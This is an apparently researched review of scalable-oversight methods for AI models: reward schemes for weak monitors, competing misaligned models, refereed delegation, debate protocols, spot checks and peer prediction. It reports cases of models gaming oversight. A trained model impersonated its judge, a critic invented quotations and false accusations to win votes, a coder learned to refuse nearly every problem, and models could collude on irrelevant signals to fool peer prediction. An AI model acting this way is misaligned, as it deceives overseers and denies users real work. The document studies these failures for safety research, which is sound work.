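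If the biases are 1 and −1, their average is zero, so the pair gains nothing by moving both settings in the same direction. The pair and the supervisor would both gain if the settings were closer together than they are at equilibrium, within about 0.05 degrees of θ.

### A weak monitor for a strong agent

Bergemann and colleagues' last example pairs a strong agent, which sees the right action, with a weak monitor, which doesn't. The monitor can tell how the strong agent is biased, perhaps by reading its written reasoning. If the monitor is free to set the strong agent's reward, it will replace that bias with its own, so a monitor with a bias of 0.1 causes an error of 0.1. The solution is to make the monitor choose from a fixed menu, with one reward schedule for each bias the strong agent might have. Each schedule cancels one bias and rewards two extreme actions just enough to attract a strong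 agent with any other bias. A monitor that picks the wrong schedule will therefore sometimes cause an extreme action, and it loses more from this than it could gain. It does best to choose the schedule that matches the strong agent's bias, and the strong agent then takes the right action. The supervisor needs to know what biases the strong agent might have, but only an upper limit on the monitor's own bias.

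### Competition among misaligned models

All these schemes require a supervisor who controls the rewards. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, consider a user who doesn't, because rival companies built the models to serve their own interests. Each company commits to a model in advance. The user knows how the models behave and makes the best use of them, asking for information and then taking an action that affects everyone.

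The paper's central assumption is that some weighted average of the companies' payoffs, plus a constant, is within ε of the user's payoff for every action and every state of the world. No single company's payoff has to be that close. In the paper's example, a doctor uses medical models from several drug companies. Each model favours effective treatments but also favours its own company's drugs. If every relevant company takes part, the commercial biases cancel in the average.

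Under this assumption, the user's expected payoff in any equilibrium is at most 2ε below what a perfectly aligned model would provide. This holds if the user evaluates all the models and relies on the best one. It also holds if the user consults them all, provided an aligned model could have led the user to the best action.

The proof for a user who picks one model is by contradiction. Suppose that in equilibrium the user does worse than the result allows. Any company could then win the user by switching to the model that a perfectly aligned company would offer. The switch would raise the user's payoff by more than 2ε, which would also raise the weighted average of the companies' payoffs. At least one company would therefore gain by switching, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium.

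Biases of 1 and −2 in the data centre fit this assumption exactly. If x is the error in a single temperature setting, the agents' losses are (x − 1)² and (x + 2)². Two thirds of the first plus one third of the second is x² + 2, which is the user's loss plus a constant. Weights that work exist exactly when the two biases are on opposite sides of zero. The user doesn't need to know the weights, whereas the supervisor in the coupled-reward scheme had to know the curve.

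This result seems to conflict with Krishna and Morgan's finding that two opposed experts won't reveal everything in a single round of advice. The results differ because Krishna and Morgan's experts decide what to say after learning the facts, while a company in Collina and colleagues' setup commits to its model's behaviour beforehand. Collina and colleagues think this describes current language models well, since a company trains a model at great expense and then deploys it with fixed weights, but that it may describe future agents less well if they keep adapting as they work.

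The companies also have to respond to one another. Collina and colleagues show this with a criminal trial in which the defendant is guilty with probability 2/3. The prosecutor gains only from convictions and the defence only from acquittals, and their payoffs add up to the court's. Suppose each side plans its evidence as if the other didn't exist. The court would convict without any evidence, so the prosecutor has no reason to reveal anything. The defence can present its evidence so that the court acquits every innocent defendant and half of the guilty ones. The court is then right two thirds of the time, no better than if it convicted everyone. A prosecutor who took the defence's strategy into account would do better by revealing all the facts.

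Collina and colleagues tested whether a weighted average of real models' views can come close to a person's views. They had GPT-4.1 mini rate 1,000 ethical scenarios, using one prompt to represent the user and 100 reworded versions to represent imperfectly aligned models. The best weighted average of the 100 had about half the squared error of the best single version. For film ratings by real people, a weighted average cut the error by more than 70%. A simple average did worse than the best single version on films, so the weights matter. Survey answers from real people and nine language models showed the same general pattern.

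These tests support the assumption but don't show companies competing. To study competition, Collina and colleagues calculated equilibria from small tables of payoffs, with up to six companies and nine actions. The user never did worse than the theory predicted, and usually did better. Adding a second company often made a large difference.

Two models may be too few if nobody chose them for their opposite biases. Collina and colleagues calculate how many models would be enough for a simple average to come within ε of the user's payoff, if the models are right on average and have independent random errors. With ten actions, ten states of the world, payoffs between 0 and 1, and an ε of 0.1, their formula gives 415 models for 95% confidence, though shared errors would make that number unreliable.

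Their theorem rules out only changes that one company makes alone, but the assumption behind it also limits what companies can gain by colluding. If ε is zero, anything that hurts the user lowers the weighted average of the companies' payoffs. Starting from the user's best outcome, the companies therefore can't all gain at the user's expense unless those that gain compensate those that lose. With biases of 1 and −2, a setting half a degree too cool lowers the first company's payoff by 1.25 and raises the second's by 1.75, so the second could compensate the first and still gain.

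## The case for keeping a judge for small disputes

Under the payment rules described so far, the supervisor compares reports and never looks at the program. Two models that settle on the same false report can therefore earn as much as two honest ones, and sometimes more. Advocates of debate conclude that agreement is informative only if either model could have challenged a false report before a judge and won. The judge must be able to settle any one small dispute, but may rarely have to.

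The cleanest version of this argument comes from cloud computing, where every step of the work has a definite right answer.

### Searching for the first disputed step

Suppose a client with a weak computer needs the result of a very long calculation and rents two servers to run it. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011), in *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, showed how the client can be sure of getting the right answer if at least one server is honest. They call the approach refereed delegation. With two servers, it works roughly like this:

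1. Both servers run the program and report the result. If the results match, the client accepts them.
2. If the results differ, the client asks each server for the state of its computation at the halfway point.
3. If those states match, the servers first diverge in the second half. Otherwise they diverge in the first half. The client then asks about the middle of that half, and so on.
4. Eventually one step is left, with the servers agreeing on the state before it and disagreeing on the state after it. The client carries out that step and sees who is wrong.

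A million is about 2^20, so a computation of a million steps needs about 20 rounds, and a billion steps need about 30. The state may be too large to send each time, so the servers send a short code computed from it by a function for which nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same code. Canetti and colleagues built a working version for Windows programs and tested it on commercial clouds. For a narrower class of computations, their *Two 1-Round Protocols for Delegation of Computation* (2011) reduces the exchange to one round. *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (2019) shortens the search by comparing a list of intermediate states in each round. With 100 states in each list, a million steps take three rounds.

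If server A is honest, every state it reports is correct, so the first state where B differs from A is a mistake, and the last step exposes it. But if both servers submit the same false result, the search never starts and the client accepts it. If they submit different false results, the client may reject one and keep the other. *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* calls the assumption of one honest party too strong for a network in which everyone acts for gain, since there may be no such party.

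### A referee who never has to work

Kong, Peikert and colleagues (2019), in *Outsourcing Computation*, drop the assumption of honesty and rely on rewards. Each server submits its answer with a code summarising its whole computation. If the submissions match, the client pays both servers a modest fee. If they don't, the client searches for the disputed step, then pays the winner a much larger sum and the loser nothing.

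Suppose the fee is 5, the prize is 50, and running the program costs a server 2. The servers consider inventing an answer together and saving themselves the work. In a simplified version with only these two options, A's payoffs are:

| | A runs the program | A submits the invented answer |
|---|---|---|
| B runs the program | 3 | 0 |
| B submits the invented answer | 48 | 5 |

A and B each do better by running the program, whatever the other does. Without the referee, the invented answer would earn each of them 5 and honest work only 3. Kong and colleagues prove that honest computation is the only equilibrium of their full mechanism, even if the servers can talk to each other, provided they can't make binding promises about sharing the money. In that equilibrium the client only compares two submissions and doesn't use the referee, but removing the referee would make the invented answer profitable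 again.

In *Refereed Learning*, Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2025) studied whether opposed parties could manage with no access to the truth when a client is choosing between two predictive models. In their example, a researcher wants to know which of two models better predicts how proteins interact, and each test of a prediction requires an expensive laboratory experiment. If the researcher can tolerate an error of one percentage point, testing the models directly takes on the order of 10,000 experiments. One powerful but untrusted assistant reduces this to about 100. With two competing assistants, one of whom is honest, the researcher needs at most one.

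The researcher picks a random sample of proteins and asks both assistants for the true results. If the assistants disagree on any of them, the researcher runs one of the disputed experiments and from then on believes the assistant who was right about it. That experiment is hard to do without, because a dishonest assistant can follow the protocol perfectly while pretending that the worse model is always correct, and the researcher can't refute this without seeing a true result that contradicts it. One experiment is enough because the researcher can choose which result to check. Canetti and colleagues show that finding a contradicting result through randomly chosen experiments would take about 100 of them at the same error tolerance.

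They also argue that such protocols often seem to work when both parties are self-interested and opposed, rather than one being honest. As evidence, they report that competing, strategic providers use a refereed-delegation protocol commercially.

### Putting a person in the client's place

The 2018 debate proposal by Irving, Christiano and Amodei uses a human judge in the role that refereed delegation gives to the client's own computer. They proved that a judge with limited ability can settle questions much harder than those the judge could solve alone, if two debaters of unlimited ability break the questions down.

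*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a company's code. One model writes the change and another reviews it. The reviewer says a certain function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first model traces through the function to defend it. The reviewer objects to one line of the trace, which calls a library, and the first model cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the company runs a different version. A person can check the version number in a minute without understanding the rest of the code.

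Real models have limited ability, and in the 2018 version an honest debater might need an exponential number of steps to win. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest debater's work stays manageable even if the opponent has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements per debate is also fixed, so a person rating a contract drafted by a model would read a set number of sentences however long the contract was. The protocols only work if the debaters can write out their reasoning in full, in a form that people could check step by step if they had the time.

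People give these judgements during training. Once the models are in use, they still debate, but without a person taking part, and the supervisor trusts the first model's answer unless the second points out a flaw. This is supervision by agreement, and it relies on what the models learned when a judge was present.

### When neither side can find the flaw

In refereed delegation, the honest server has a complete record of the computation and can always show where the other server went wrong, but a debater may know that an argument is false without knowing which step is wrong.

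Brown-Cohen and colleagues give an example from number theory. Suppose a large number is the product of two primes. A quick test shows both models that the number isn't prime, but neither can find its factors. Model A claims that it is prime. A divides the range where the smaller factor could lie into ten intervals and claims that each contains no factor. Exactly one of those claims is false. If model B has to choose which to attack, it has a 10% chance of picking the right one. A then divides that interval into ten, and after six rounds B's chance of having picked the right interval every time is one in a million, so B almost always loses despite being right. Beth Barnes described this "obfuscated arguments problem" in 2020, after it arose in experiments with human debaters.

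Prover-estimator debate gives B an easier task:

1. A, the prover, splits its claim into smaller claims.
2. B, the estimator, states how likely each of them is to be true.
3. A picks one and says whether B's probability is too high, too low or about right.
4. A splits that claim in turn, and the process repeats until a person can judge the claim that remains.

In the last round, A gains or loses the difference between the person's verdict and B's probability. Suppose B says 60% and A says that is too low. A gains 0.4 if the person finds the claim true and loses 0.6 if not, and B's reward is the opposite of A's. If the claim really has a 60% chance of being true, A gains nothing on average by challenging B's probability in either direction.

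In earlier rounds, A is rewarded for correctly saying whether B's previous probability is higher or lower than the one implied by B's estimates for the smaller claims. A dishonest estimator must eventually contradict either its earlier estimates or the judge. Because the stakes rise each round, it then loses more than it had gained.

In the example, B can say that the number certainly isn't prime and that each interval has a 90% chance of containing no factor. If A knows no more than B about where the factor is, A can't profit from challenging any of these figures, so B no longer has to find the flaw.

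The challenge is a form of cut-and-choose. As in the earlier bet on a claim, B names a price and A decides which side of the bet to take, but here A may also decline. The argument is handled differently, because A both divides it and picks the piece to pursue.

The guarantee that B can compete with A has two limitations. The bound on B's computing effort includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims A makes at a time. That factor is 64 for two claims and more than a billion for ten, so the result is useful only if A splits its argument into a few parts at each stage. The proof also shows that B has a good strategy without giving a practical way to find it. It constructs the strategy from the true answers, which would take exponential computing power to obtain, so in practice training would have to discover the strategy.

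### Arguments that depend on every step

An honest prover can be sure of winning only if its argument is stable, meaning that small errors in judging the smaller claims it rests on cause only small errors in judging its conclusion. Formally, if the probability of misjudging each smaller claim is at most ε, the probability of misjudging the conclusion must be at most ρ × ε, for a fairly small number ρ.

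Suppose two thirds of published studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is that a majority do. To overturn that conclusion, a sixth of all studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones, would have to be wrong. Errors can therefore flip the conclusion every time only if each favourable study has at least a 25% chance of being wrong, so ρ is 4 regardless of the number of studies.

Suppose a proof has ten steps, all of which must be right, and exactly one step, chosen at random, is wrong each time. Each step has only a 10% chance of error, but the proof always fails. Here ρ is 10, the same as the number of steps. With every round, the reward for honesty shrinks by a factor of ρ, and the number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows by the same factor. Six rounds would take about 4,000 debates if ρ is 4 and a million if it is 10. In the older kind of debate, B would also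 need a million debates to catch the flaw once by guessing.

Barnes made this objection in the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a shorter account of the protocol. She wrote that the stability condition excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof, and that she didn't think the protocol solved her original examples. In July 2026, a corrected version of the full paper replaced the definition of stability because of an error in the main theorem. The new definition allows some accumulation, but with the trade-off just calculated. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving mathematical steps to a formal proof checker and using debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

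If an argument isn't stable, the protocol errs on the side of rejecting it. B can defeat a true argument by giving slightly low probabilities to many of its parts, but a false argument still loses on average. A supervisor would therefore reject some correct answers without accepting more wrong ones. For the same reason, a low average reward for A is a sign that training hasn't worked.

Both results assume that B has access to the same knowledge and methods as A. In the online discussion, Irving said that if A were a stronger or very different model, it could make arguments that B couldn't defend against. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) objects more broadly that the assumptions of equal ability and one truthful debater may both be unrealistic. It proposes protocols in which a person questions a single model instead. One of its two methods works only if the conclusion still holds when a small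 share of the answers from people or databases are wrong, a condition similar to stability.

### What happened when models trained by debate

Nobody has published a training run that follows the prover-estimator rules. The best evidence on debate training is the Google DeepMind experiment by Kenton and colleagues, in which a model trained without a critic learned to impersonate the judge. In the debate version, the same model also acted as a critic that read each solution and wrote a short objection before the weaker judge voted. The critic's reward was the share of votes against the solution.

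| Training method | Best accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic recovered about 45% of what the developers lost by not using the answer key. Accuracy then stayed near its best level, and the judge remained about as good at telling right answers from wrong ones. This stability is more useful than the partial recovery, because developers who don't know when to stop training need a method that doesn't deteriorate if they train too long.

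To get this result, Kenton and colleagues limited critics to between 50 and 150 words. Without a limit, critics won almost every debate with long objections that swayed the judge. Kenton and colleagues think trained debaters will manipulate the judge unless the rules restrain them. In a test with a deliberately weakened judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the question. Letting the solver reply made up for much of the judge's weakness. They also mention a similar experiment by Wells and others (2026), in which accuracy rose but the critic increasingly won with spurious objections.

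The critic's behaviour is discouraging for anyone hoping to rely on agreement. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely conceded, because conceding lost it votes. A supervisor could have taken the critic's silence as a sign that an answer was safe, as in doubly-efficient debate, but this critic was hardly ever silent. Preliminary versions that allowed draws did no better than training without a critic.

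The experiment also didn't reduce the question to a small dispute. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, which could mean redoing the whole problem if the solver's reasoning contained a mistake. So the results support giving the solver an opponent, but provide little evidence about whether a judge can do the job by checking only one disputed step.

### Letting the models settle it themselves

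In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the opposite approach by telling models to cooperate. They gave two models difficult multiple-choice questions in science and other graduate subjects and kept 620 on which the models disagreed and one of them was right. Under debate, each model had to defend its original answer for five turns. Under disagreement resolution, the models looked for the point that caused their disagreement, and either could adopt the other's answer. A much weaker model then read the exchange and chose an answer.

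| Method | Judge's average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two separate arguments, no exchange | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Always following the stronger model | 64.6% |

The comparison with debate is less impressive than it looks, because the debate judge did only about as well as a coin toss between the two answers. A supervisor who knew which model was stronger would have done slightly better by ignoring the discussion and accepting that model's answer. The average also combines two very different results. Discussion between GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking produced 67.6% accuracy, better than Kimi's 64.9% alone. Discussion between GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 produced 56.5%, well below Claude's 64.4% alone.

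The judge had almost no part in the results. Each pair of models reached agreement at least 96% of the time, and where Jiang and colleagues report the judge's choices, it accepted 605 of 607 agreed answers. Nearly four in ten of those answers were wrong. Even models that are trying to help can often agree on wrong answers when the judge can't overrule them. The researchers assumed the models were honest and trained none of them, and they accept that a dishonest model would undermine this method as much as it would undermine debate.

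In a comparison of judges, however, disagreement resolution helped the weakest judges most, raising their accuracy by about 6 points over debate, while stronger judges did about 3 points better with debate. Kenton and colleagues' judge could solve two thirds of its problems unaided, compared with a fifth for the judges in this comparison. That may be part of the reason debate did better in their experiment, since a judge benefits from an opponent's objection only if it can tell whether the objection is sound.

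### How many answers to check

A judge who hears only disputes will never see an agreed answer. Spot checks fill that gap. Suppose a model gains G by lying, the supervisor checks a share r of answers against ground truth, and a model caught lying loses P. Honesty pays if

r × P > G.

If a lie is worth 2 points and the penalty is 100, the supervisor has to check more than 2% of answers to deter lying. With a penalty of 1,000, checking just over 0.2% is enough. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) traces this reasoning to the economist Gary Becker, who in 1968 described criminals as weighing their gains against the chance and severity of punishment.

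Setting an enormous penalty for lying and checking almost nothing can fail if the checker is also a model that responds to rewards. Suppose an auditor gains 10 for catching a lie and loses 1 for each check. Checking is worthwhile only if more than 10% of answers are lies. With a penalty of 100, in equilibrium the first model lies 10% of the time and the auditor checks 2% of answers. If the supervisor doubles the penalty to 200, the auditor checks only 1%, and the first model still lies 10% of the time. The heavier penalty reduces checking but not lying, because the auditor stops checking when lies become too rare.

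A supervisor can avoid this by fixing the rate of checks in advance. Agarwal and colleagues instead use a controller that adjusts both models' rewards throughout training. They tested this with two copies of a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, one writing code and the other auditing it. The rate of confident wrong answers was 52% lower than with the best alternative they tested. When they trained the code-writing model without an auditor, it learned to refuse nearly every problem. Refereed delegation avoids the auditor's problem by starting a check when two answers differ, so nobody has to decide whether a check is worth the effort.

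### Does peer prediction help or get in the way?

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown argue that when a supervisor can check a few answers, checking even fewer and using peer prediction for the rest can make matters worse, because models can coordinate on something irrelevant but easy to determine, such as whether a program has an even number of lines.

In the earlier example, careful reading gives the right answer 80% of the time and counting lines gives it 50% of the time. Suppose the effort of careful reading is equivalent to losing 0.03 points, while counting lines takes no effort. The supervisor checks a share r of programs against ground truth and awards 1 point for each correct answer. If the supervisor gives a fixed reward for the unchecked programs, careful reading earns a model 0.3 × r more points on average, which outweighs the effort when r is above 10%.

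Now suppose the supervisor replaces the flat fee with Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule. If the other model is counting lines, then doing the same earns 0.5 points per unchecked program, and careful reading earns nothing. Reading carefully now pays only if

0.3 × r > 0.5 × (1 − r) + 0.03,

which means checking more than 66% of programs. Peer prediction has made the honest model's position worse, since it rewards conformity wherever the supervisor isn't looking.

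One good reply to this is to raise the reward for a correct answer on a checked program. If the reward is 100 points, the supervisor has to check 1.7% of programs with peer prediction and 0.1% with a flat fee, and both numbers are small. A stronger reply is that the calculation assumes the models are already counting lines. If the other model is honest, careful reading earns 0.18 points per program under peer prediction even without checks, which is six times the effort it takes, measured in points. A flat fee would give a model no reason to read any program that it knew the supervisor wouldn't check.

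The dispute is largely about which equilibrium the models will reach. A supervisor who wants a guarantee against the worst equilibrium should prefer plain spot checks, but peer prediction can greatly reduce the checking needed if there is reason to think the models will start out honest and stay that way.

### Checks without an answer key

All of this assumes that a check reveals the truth. Suppose it reveals only a person's opinion, and the person rejects a share s of false answers and a share w of true ones. An honest model then also gets penalised sometimes, and honesty pays only if

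r × (s − w) × P > G.

The Python programmers whom Kaufman, Murali and colleagues tested rejected 49% of incorrect assertions and 26% of correct ones, a difference of 23 percentage points. A supervisor relying on them would need more than four times as many checks as one with an answer key, or a penalty more than four times as large. That might be feasible, but 23 points is an average, and a model can choose which falsehoods to tell. If people accept a falsehood as readily as the truth, the difference, s − w, is zero and no penalty is large enough. If they find it *more* convincing than the truth, the checks penalize true statements more often than false ones, so adding checks makes things worse.

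The supervisor can also mix in questions with known answers. This works as long as the models can't tell them apart from the real ones, which is harder to ensure if nobody can answer the real questions. Kenton and colleagues say the most critical question their work leaves open is whether debate's benefits carry over to tasks without checkable answers.

Debate's advocates hope that even a question nobody can check will break down into pieces that people judge well, but the debaters choose the pieces. In the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Charlie Steiner asked what would happen if people tended to believe claims with a positive tone and doubt negative ones. The prover writes the claims and picks which to pursue, so it could steer every debate towards claims that people misjudge. Irving agreed that this was "a big issue", particularly because many organisations plan to use such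 methods to supervise AI systems doing safety research, and people tend to be optimistic about new safety schemes.

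## Do players report honestly in practice? Experiments with people and language models

How much peer prediction helps a supervisor depends on which equilibrium the players reach, which can't be determined by mathematics alone. Experiments with people have had mixed results. Experiments with language models look more encouraging, but hardly any gave a model the chance to learn that dishonest reports earn a higher reward.

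### People paid to match each other

In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) ran a controlled experiment on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The players read a story about children trick-or-treating at a house that is equally likely to be one of two types. M&M's make up 20% of the sweets at one type and 70% at the other, and the rest are gummy bears. Each child secretly receives one sweet, and a clown who can't see it asks which kind it was. The clown then pays the children based on how their answers compare. The instructions made clear that a child could claim either kind.

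In all, 1,988 people played 861 games. The games that used peer prediction had three or four players, who stayed together for 20 or 30 rounds. They couldn't talk, but they saw a summary of what the others had claimed in earlier rounds. Each earned $1 plus a bonus equal to their average payment per round. In the first version, the payment depended on one other player's claim:

| | Other player claims M&M's | Other player claims gummy bears |
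|---|---|---|
| Player claims M&M's | $1.50 | $0.10 |
| Player claims gummy bears | $0.30 | $1.20 |

If the others are honest, a player holding gummy bears expects $0.90 for saying so and $0.57 for lying, so honesty is an equilibrium. Players earn $0.91 on average when everyone is honest, but $1.50 each when everyone always claims M&M's. By the end, about 46% of games had settled on everyone claiming M&M's, up from 8% at the start, and only 5% had settled on honesty.

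The payments also make honesty fragile. A player holding gummy bears earns more on average by lying if there is more than a 21% chance that the other player always claims M&M's.

Gao and colleagues then changed the payments to make fixed answers harder to coordinate on or less profitable:

| Payment rule | Average pay if all are honest | Games that ended in fixed answers | Games that ended in honesty |
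|---|---|---|---|
| Always claiming M&M's pays most | $0.91 | 46% | 5% |
| Both fixed answers pay the same | $0.98 | 36% | Under 4% |
| Unanimous claims are not an equilibrium | $0.90 | Under 5% | None |
| Unanimous claims pay only $0.15 | $0.50 | Under 2% | None |

The last two rules prevented most fixed answers but didn't make the players honest. Many seemed to choose almost at random. Under the second rule, players had no financial reason to prefer one sweet to the other, yet in games where they settled on a fixed answer, it was usually gummy bears. Gummy bears were slightly more common, at 55% of sweets, and some players said afterwards that they had used this to coordinate. Two AI models that have learned which answer is more common could do the same without communicating.

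A fifth group played alone and was paid a flat $0.90 per round, whatever they claimed. Two thirds of them told the truth in every round. Gao and colleagues suggest that honesty was the easiest choice when players had nothing to gain by thinking harder, and that peer prediction prompted people to look for a better strategy. They also point out that honesty took no effort in this game, because players only had to read the screen. Peer prediction may do more good when finding the answer takes work. The comparison is also imperfect because the flat-fee players never saw anyone else's claims.

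In 2012, Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec surveyed psychologists anonymously about their own questionable research practices. More psychologists admitted to these practices when the survey used Prelec's Bayesian truth serum.

### People paid to predict other forecasters

Peer comparisons also worked well in Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), *Reciprocal Scoring*. Their method rewards forecasters for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say, so that organisers can score questions whose answers may never be known. To test the method against actual results, they asked 1,284 people about ten outcomes less than four weeks away, including COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather.

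The researchers randomly assigned these people to three groups, each with five prizes of $100. In one group, the prizes went to the forecasts closest to the actual outcomes. In another, they went to those closest to the forecasts of 17 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. The control group's prizes went to people drawn at random. Lower scores in this table mean smaller errors:

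| Group | Error in best guesses | Error across the full range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Random prizes | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Prizes for matching the superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Prizes for matching the outcome | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| The superforecasters themselves | −0.87 | −0.82 |

People paid to match the superforecasters made best guesses about as accurate as those of people paid to match reality. They did slightly but significantly worse on the second measure, which also counted how people expressed their uncertainty. Both groups did better than the group with random prizes.

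In a second study, two teams of about a dozen experienced forecasters estimated how 13 policies would affect American deaths from COVID-19. Each forecaster's bonus depended on how close their estimates were to the other team's median. The teams did not communicate, but their rankings of the policies for 2020 had a correlation of 0.83. In an anonymous survey, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said their reports had sometimes differed from their beliefs, by an estimated 15% on average.

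Nobody can check most of those estimates, because the policies were hypothetical. But the teams also estimated how many deaths there would be without a change in policy. Their combined median for 2020 was 280,000, well below the actual total of just under 379,000. The error is consistent with honest reporting, but it shows that the teams' agreement revealed little about their accuracy.

### Why the two experiments disagree

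The biggest difference is whom the players had to match. In Karger and colleagues' first study, participants had to match superforecasters, who were competing for accuracy prizes and had no reason to match them back. A participant who wanted to coordinate on an easy answer therefore had nobody to coordinate with. The review *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes this experiment as closer to scoring people against a trusted proxy for the truth than to reciprocal scoring. Gao and colleagues' players had to match one another, so they could coordinate on the easy answer.

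For a supervisor of AI models, such a panel serves the same purpose as the trusted examiner in Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme, and it has to come from outside the two models. The panel can also be wrong. According to *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters gave probabilities of only 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% to the scores that language models later achieved on three standard tests. A model rewarded for matching that panel would have earned the most reward by underestimating AI progress too.

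Effort explains some of the rest. People in the sweets game already knew the answer, so an incentive could only tempt them to report something else. Forecasters have to look things up, and both kinds of accuracy prize gave them a reason to do so. The sweets game also had only two possible claims and gave players at least 20 rounds to learn what the others were doing. Forecasters would find it much harder to converge on an arbitrary oil price in a single attempt.

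A preference for the truth can also help, but how much depends on the payments. In Karger and colleagues' model, forecasters care both about being right and about being close to the average forecast. If a forecaster gives closeness nine times as much weight as being right, and everyone else adds 100 to their honest estimate, the forecaster does best by adding 90. If everyone reasons this way, the addition falls to 81, then to 73, and eventually to zero. A small preference for the truth wouldn't have had this effect in the first version of the sweets game. Once the others always claimed M&M's, a player lost $1.20 by honestly reporting gummy bears, so only a player who valued honesty at more than $1.20 would have begun to move the group back.

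Karger and colleagues' second study had no outside panel and is closer to the case of two AI models. For this kind of comparison, they recommend teams large enough for useful information to reach both sides. If each person has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, there is a 0.5% chance that all 50 people on a team will miss it. A forecaster who has read the article can therefore expect the other team to take it into account. If the other side is a single model with the same 10% chance, it will miss the article 90% of the time, so a model that has read the article does best to ignore it.

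### A weak model as the expert

Qiu and colleagues provide the most thorough test of peer prediction on language models. Their method gives models three roles:

1. The participants each answer a question. The supervisor picks one answer as the source and another as the target.
2. The expert, a separate and possibly much weaker model, estimates how likely the target's answer is without seeing the source's answer.
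3. The expert then sees the source's answer and estimates the probability again.

The source's score is

log P(target's answer, given the source's answer) − log P(target's answer).

The participants take turns as source and target, and their scores are averages over all the rounds. The scores depend entirely on the expert's probabilities, though the expert isn't a judge in the usual sense because it doesn't decide which answer is right. The method includes a reward for experts that state their probabilities honestly, but Qiu and colleagues didn't use this reward in their experiments because they expected weak models not to be deceptive.

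In the earlier example, half of all programs are flawed and two models each read a program correctly 80% of the time. If the source reports a flaw, the expert raises the probability that the target will also report one from 50% to 68%. If the target does, the source scores ln(0.68 / 0.50) = 0.31. If the target reports no flaw, the source scores ln(0.32 / 0.50) = −0.45. An honest source averages 0.07, and one that reverses its answers while the target and the expert stay honest averages −0.21.

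The real answers were usually 300 to 1,000 words long and included the model's reasoning. The expert saw three earlier questions with both participants' answers, and the software calculated the probability the expert assigned to the target's exact text. Most of that text was reasoning, so a participant's final answer had only a small direct effect on the score.

### What the two theorems require

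Qiu and colleagues' first theorem assumes that all the models share a prior, meaning they agree on how likely each combination of answers is. It is then an equilibrium for every participant and expert to be honest, and no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher average score. The proof uses the fact that the average score equals the mutual information between the two answers, which a model can't increase by altering its own answer.

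The second part of this result considers only strategies in which each model reports some function of its own private answer, so it doesn't apply to two models that say "flaw" whenever a program has an even number of lines. Once the expert had learned this pattern, each model would score ln(1 / 0.5) = 0.69, about ten times its score for honesty.

Models trained on different data may not share a prior. The second theorem therefore lets their priors differ, provided that all of them are random draws from the same population and don't differ too much. Honesty is then approximately an equilibrium if there are enough participants and experts, because a lie that suits one target's beliefs won't suit a large and varied group. The number required is at least

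(16 × V / ε) × log(V / ε + k / δ).

V measures how much the models' probabilities can vary, ε is the most a model could gain by lying, k is the number of possible answers, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. If one model's answer never changes the probability of another's by a factor of more than about 1.6, and the models' prior probabilities differ by at most a factor of two, V is 1.14. With two possible answers, limiting the gain from lying to 0.05 with 95% confidence then takes about 1,500 participants and 1,500 experts. The second theorem therefore offers no useful guarantee to a supervisor with two models, and any assurance of honesty depends on how close the models' priors are.

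### Training a deceptive model to be truthful

To test whether the score could correct dishonesty, Qiu and colleagues first trained Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), on 50,000 deceptive answers. This made the model less accurate. They then had four copies of the original model answer questions and instructed one of them to deceive. A much smaller expert model, with 0.135 billion parameters, scored the answers. The researchers made 120,000 pairs, each with a high-scoring and a low-scoring answer to the same question, and trained the model that had learned from deceptive answers to prefer the high-scoring answer.

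This restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than choosing the pairs with a judge, even one with 7 billion parameters. The questions came from 85 subjects, and the researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

Qiu and colleagues take this as evidence that the score is robust when a model trains against it, but their experiment was an easier test. They fixed all the pairs in advance, so the model got no scores for new answers of its own and couldn't learn which kinds of lie scored well and use them more often. Kenton and colleagues' model did have that opportunity, and it learned to impersonate the judge. Qiu and colleagues' test was also easier because three of the four copies that produced the pairs were honest, which helped the score pick out the deceptive one.

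The experiment shows that a tiny expert can select good training data from mostly honest answers, but not where two models would end up if each kept learning to raise its own score. When the researchers trained ordinary models on the same kind of data, they changed very little. That is reassuring about side effects, but those models were already fairly truthful.

### A larger gap can help

In most of their other tests, Qiu and colleagues didn't train any models. They told some participants to answer honestly and others to give false but convincing answers, then measured how well the scores distinguished the two groups. The experts had between 135 million and 7 billion parameters, and the participants had 2, 8 or 27 billion.

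The scores identified deception better when the participants were much larger than the expert. They still worked when the participants were more than a hundred times larger, far beyond the size gap at which ordinary judges did worse than chance. This is the most promising result for overseeing models more capable than any trusted supervisor.

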